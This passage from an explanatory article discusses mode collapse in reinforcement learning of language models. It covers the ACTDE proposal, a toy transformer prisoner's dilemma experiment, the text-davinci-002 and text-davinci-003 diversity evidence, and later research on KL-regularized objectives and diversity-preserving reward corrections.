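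Sinha and colleagues later proposed dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. This stops common outcomes from gaining just because they are sampled more often, and the policy settles at a different end point, with probabilities proportional to the rewards. "Wedding" would get 67%, cookies 52% and wireheading 91%. Large rewards skew the policy much less than under a softmax. An outcome with a reward of 0 ends with zero probability, which no finite reward can produce under ACTDE. The rule has no such end point for negative rewards, so the robot's trainer would have to rescale them first.

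### A transformer against its own last move

Turner and Einhorn then tested whether ACTDE avoids collapse in a neural network, where one set of parameters produces all the logits. Einhorn used minGPT, a small transformer, with 3 layers and an embedding size of 12. Its vocabulary had two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The network took the history of moves as input and produced the next move.

The game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns more in any single round but two cooperators do better than two defectors. The model played against its own previous move. The reward was 0.5 for cooperating after cooperation, 2 for defecting after cooperation, −0.74 for defecting after defection, and −1.76 for cooperating after defection. Defecting raises the immediate reward but leaves the model facing a defector in the next round. With a discount of 0.5, the best plan is to alternate between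 cooperating and defecting, whatever the previous move was.

The post compares the results with a softmax over the strategies' returns, averaged over the two possible previous moves. The shares in the last column follow from the returns the post lists.

| Strategy | Return after cooperation | Return after defection | Average | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 1.492 | −1.015 | 0.24 | 42% |
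| Always defect | 1.261 | −1.477 | −0.11 | 29% |
| Always cooperate | 1.000 | −1.261 | −0.13 | 29% |

PPO learned to alternate almost immediately, and its runs looked nearly identical. Alternating is the best strategy, so PPO also solved the game, and the experiment cannot show that its collapse did any harm.

The figures here come from written descriptions of the post's graphs, because its text gives no numbers for the training curves. Over 10 trials with ACTDE, the average probability of alternating rose above 0.9, then fell to about 0.7 by 10,000 epochs. Single runs were much less steady, and in one the probability swung between 0.4 and 0.9.

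ACTDE passed the proposal's own test, since the network did not settle on one strategy. The result did not confirm the softmax prediction of 0.42, because 0.7 is well above that and the curve was still falling. The prediction assumes $\eta = \alpha$, but the effective ratio is unknown in a network with shared parameters. A ratio of about 4 would give 0.7 and one of about 8 would give 0.9, so no single ratio fits the whole curve.

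A softmax over whole strategies may also be the wrong prediction, because ACTDE applies to single moves. Solving its equations for this game, with equal rates and a separate number for each move, gives a player that switches about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a player that tosses a coin. The PPO curve for alternating starts at 0.5, which suggests that the graphs count switches between consecutive moves. If so, the softmax policy and a random one would look almost the same on the graphs.

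Turner and Einhorn suspected that the policy was drifting towards uniform choice. In a trial with different payoffs, the probabilities moved somewhat past the softmax levels and closer to uniform. They wrote that it would be "pretty disappointing" if ACTDE generally ended at a uniform policy, since such a policy has learned nothing from its rewards. One plausible reason for a drift is that ACTDE doesn't correct changes in the policy when the Q-values are accurate, so small network errors could shift it over thousands of epochs.

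The results also depended on implementation details, such as whether the value and Q-value outputs could influence the rest of the network and which loss function trained the value output. Another detail was whitening, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. PPO gave the same result with or without whitening, but it matters more for ACTDE, because the method relies on errors shrinking to zero and whitening makes small errors large again.

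Einhorn also built a test in which pretrained language models of up to 20 billion parameters played text adventure games. The models failed to learn the games, so he could not compare PPO with ACTDE. The post ends with an appeal for someone to try ACTDE in RLHF. Turner offered that person half an hour of feedback a week and, if necessary, help finding funding.

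## What the argument explains about language models

The best-known example of mode collapse in a language model turned out to be a poor test of Turner's argument. When janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model gave 97 far more probability than any other number. The older model davinci, which was trained only to predict text, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost identically every time that there is no one answer, often giving each word more than 99% probability. Janus also raised the sampling temperature, which flattens the word probabilities. The answers barely changed at 1.4 and became nonsense at 1.9.

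*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to a comment there, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of texts. The texts were human-written demonstrations and model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another commenter that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 may have copied their collapse, but outsiders could not check.

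Fine-tuning on top-rated samples is also similar to reinforcement learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a reward of 1 for correct outputs, 0 for all others and no KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss at each step equals the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the correct outputs from that step. Reinforcement learning repeats this with new samples from the updated model, whereas text-davinci-002 learned from a fixed collection. Perfect imitation would only reproduce the frequencies in that collection, so the preference for 97 must have come from the collection or from the way the network generalized from it.

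### The comparison with text-davinci-003

In 2023, Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, published a follow-up titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO on human feedback. Text-davinci-003 lacked the strong preference for 97. Across four random-number prompts, the models without this training did not consistently have higher entropy. Janus had also noticed that text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the narrator leaving. The older davinci did much the same in six of ten completions at a low temperature.

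The comparison was small, and OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only some of the possible words. The post also initially used davinci as the base model, although OpenAI had built both newer models on code-davinci-002. After code-davinci-002 was added, the base model no longer clearly had the lowest entropy on any prompt.

A commenter objected that the post measured the wrong thing. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002, especially in poetry. Next-word entropy could miss this, because a model may have many ways to word a story that always ends at a wedding party. For example, if a 300-word story has 3 bits of uncertainty per word, a choice among 16 equally likely endings accounts for only 4 of its 900 bits. Losing all but one of those endings would lower the average entropy per word by less than half a percent. The commenter suggested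 comparing the meanings of whole texts. Conjecture's researcher had tried this with OpenAI's text embeddings, but the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

By June 2023 Turner, too, had come to blame RLHF less. He said empirical evidence had changed his mind but did not say what the evidence was.

### From two words to RLHF

Training in the two-word example, "wedding" versus "party", can continue forever, but an RLHF run ends, often after the model has seen each prompt only a few times. In RLHF, updates also carry over between prompts, because the network uses the same parameters for every story. Rewarding a wedding in one story can make weddings more likely in others, so ten thousand prompts with one episode each may act somewhat like ten thousand episodes of a single choice. This would fit the wedding-party anecdote, but how far an update spreads depends on the network, which the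 two-word calculation leaves out.

The usual KL penalty also keeps the gap between two logits finite. With β at 0.05, the gap between "wedding" and "party" would stop at 10, which still gives "wedding" a probability of 99.995%. Without a penalty, the standard update would need about 22,000 episodes at a step size of 1 to reach that gap. A penalty of this size therefore allows nearly all of the visible collapse.

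Turner hoped that ACTDE would reduce the need for such a penalty. That hope depends on whether ACTDE adds a fixed number of logits to a language model's starting policy, as it does in the two-word case. He doubted this, writing "Maybe this is true in general (but probably not)", and the post warns that ACTDE might not work well for RLHF at scale.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of ACTDE on a language model in RLHF. Such a test would face a difficulty that is not apparent in the toy examples. RLHF usually treats the whole answer as one action, so the action's Q-value is the reward model's score. Subtracting the reward model's own output from that score would leave nothing to learn from, so ACTDE would need a second network that cannot yet predict the score when training starts.

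### Variety before and after reinforcement learning

In a controlled comparison of training stages published in 2024, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO on a reward learned from about 64,000 human comparisons, with β at 0.05. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version of the model. After PPO, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, although there was no meaningful difference on a test for logical contradictions. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which is closer to the wedding-party pattern.

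The researchers also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, without PPO. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's ordinary output. This suggests that a bias in the reward model doesn't fully account for the loss of variety after PPO, though picking from 16 samples may apply less pressure than PPO. The experiment can't separate the effects of the update equation and the objective, because PPO introduced both at once. In a second experiment, on following instructions, the researchers found no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

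*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) also followed models through the stages of training. It measured the variety of next-word predictions separately from the variety of complete outputs and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. The dispute over text-davinci-003 involved the same distinction.

Human raters could still contribute to the loss of diversity among answers to a single prompt. Suppose they slightly favour familiar wording, so the learned reward includes a term $\kappa\log\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ then raises the starting probabilities to the power $1+\kappa/\beta$ and renormalizes them. If $\kappa=\beta$, two equally good answers that start at 80% and 20% end at 94% and 6%. ACTDE has the same end point in the simple setting,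 so it would reproduce the raters' bias.

### A narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what the KL-penalized objective would produce if training solved it perfectly. Its optimum is the tilted policy at which ACTDE also stops, so any two answers end with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right]$$

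With a small β, even a slight difference in reward produces a huge ratio between the probabilities of two answers. The 2025 preprint *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the example of two answers that start out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, which the preprint describes as common, the better answer becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

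If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever β is. A correct solution that the starting model rarely produces therefore stays rare compared with a common correct one. This matters for mathematics and programming, where trainers often give every correct answer a reward of 1.

One experiment tested the equal-reward case by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, the model came to give only one of the answers. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The target preserves the starting ratio, so it can't alone explain why any run settled on 2. The training process must have added to the imbalance.

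Their remedy changes the reward of every answer $y$ above a quality threshold to

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_0(z) - \log \pi_0(y)\bigr]$$

where $z$ is the good answer that the starting model finds most likely. The bonus exactly offsets the starting model's preference, so all good answers have equal probability at the optimum. If two correct answers start at 80% and 5%, the rarer one needs a bonus of only $2.8\beta$. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

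The gains were less clear for a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a measure of word variety from 0.41 to 0.51, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. This supports the objection to Conjecture's word-level measure. With the usual KL penalty, the modified reward increased the average number of distinct answers from 3.88 to 4.14, a difference about as large as the standard error, and variety in meaning did not recover. The method also weakens the KL penalty for unusual answers with high scores, which may include texts that the reward model overrates as well as good answers that the starting model neglected.

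*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives one reason training can end up narrower than its target. With right-or-wrong rewards and β close to zero, the target is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which may still be varied. A network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to repeat one correct answer. In the paper's example, a sequence of three symbols is correct if the first and last match. The policy is given only the previous symbol, so it has no access to the first when it chooses the last. At a β of 0.2, three sequences of identical symbols make up 97% of its output, and at 0.1 a single sequence does.

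A policy of the same kind could stay much closer to the varied target, but the one that covers the target best gets the answer right only about 39% of the time. The collapse is therefore partly due to a trade-off between variety and accuracy. Dymetman found that a policy able to represent the target exactly also collapsed when β was very small, because of the path training took.

This example also bears on a disagreement about the KL penalty. The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes lost variety to the usual direction, which tends to concentrate the policy on one peak of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough policy can match the whole target in either direction. Dymetman's restricted policy cannot match the whole target, so the direction matters in this example.

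### When several answers are equally good

To support their claim that the expected-reward objective causes collapse, Sinha and colleagues derive an equation for training with exact gradients and a step size of 1:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ its advantage. For "wedding" and "party", this gives the familiar growth of $p(1-p)$. They also claim that collapse doesn't require unequal rewards, because the more likely outcome receives the larger update.

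That is wrong if every possible outcome earns the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and so is the right-hand side. Only sampling noise can start a collapse, and only if an inaccurate baseline or noisy rewards make individual advantages differ from zero.

The claim does hold when two equally good answers compete with a worse one. Suppose two correct answers start at 50% and 30% and a wrong answer at 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The correct answers have the same positive advantage, so their logits rise in proportion to their probabilities:

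$$\frac{dz_1}{dz_2} = \frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{z_1-z_2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{-z_2}-e^{-z_1}\ \text{stays constant}$$

As training eliminates the wrong answer, $z_1$ grows without limit, but $z_2$ must level off at a finite value to keep this difference constant. The first answer's share of the correct output therefore approaches 100%. It starts at 62.5% and reaches 79% when the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, 90% at 0.1%, and 97% at 0.01%, which takes about 5,000 steps.

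The expected-reward objective can't cause this preference, since it assigns both correct answers the same value. The natural policy gradient has the same objective, but with exact gradients it would keep the answers at a ratio of five to three, because it changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone. So the update equation causes the collapse here. ACTDE would also preserve the ratio in the simple setting, provided the Q-values start equal, because both logits would rise by the same amount. Turner and Einhorn's examples all have unequal rewards, and it is debatable whether collapse is a failure in those cases. Equal rewards make a better case for their proposal, although a KL penalty has the same optimum.

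Sampling noise can keep reducing a model's variety after every answer is correct. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Under the policy gradient, the variety of its paths kept falling after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. Their analysis uses a reward of 1 for a correct path and no baseline, so sampling a correct path makes it more likely, even when the average change is zero. A path that loses probability by chance is then sampled less often, so it has fewer chances to recover. They found that a KL penalty preserves variety but sometimes reduces accuracy.

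Sinha and colleagues tested their own remedy, which divides each reward by the outcome's probability, with GRPO. GRPO is a variant of PPO that uses the average reward of a group of samples as its baseline. They estimated each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and set a minimum for the estimate to prevent extreme rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one, while the modified version found all four.

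They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with many valid answers each. The scores give the percentage of valid answers that the trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of observations | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
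| Logical expressions that fit a set of inputs and outputs | 10% | 61% |

These are large improvements, and both versions had a KL penalty. The results on designing drug molecules are harder to interpret. On the more restrictive of two tasks, the modified method found 1,478 molecules above the lower quality threshold, while the standard method, REINVENT, found 1. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' preprint, REINVENT found its first hundred after only about 1,400 evaluations on a task of the same name. Sinha and colleagues' REINVENT baseline had not found a hundred after 5,000, so it may have been unusually weak.

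The method also needs outcomes that recur. In HypoSpace, a program can recognize two descriptions of the same graph as one answer. If a chatbot writes 16 different stories, each has a frequency of 1/16, so the correction multiplies every reward by the same number. To use it on a model whose stories keep ending in wedding parties, someone would first have to group the stories by their endings.

Wang and colleagues tested a method closer to ACTDE. They trained the model's logits to equal its Q-values, so that equally good next steps receive equal logits. With rewards for individual steps, the model's outputs stayed varied even at full training accuracy, and they report similar behaviour on Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks. But their reward scheme gives a correct step 1 and a wrong step 0, so the logits differ by only 1. With 100 points to choose from, sampling from a plain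 softmax of those values would usually pick a wrong step unless the trainer enlarged the differences.
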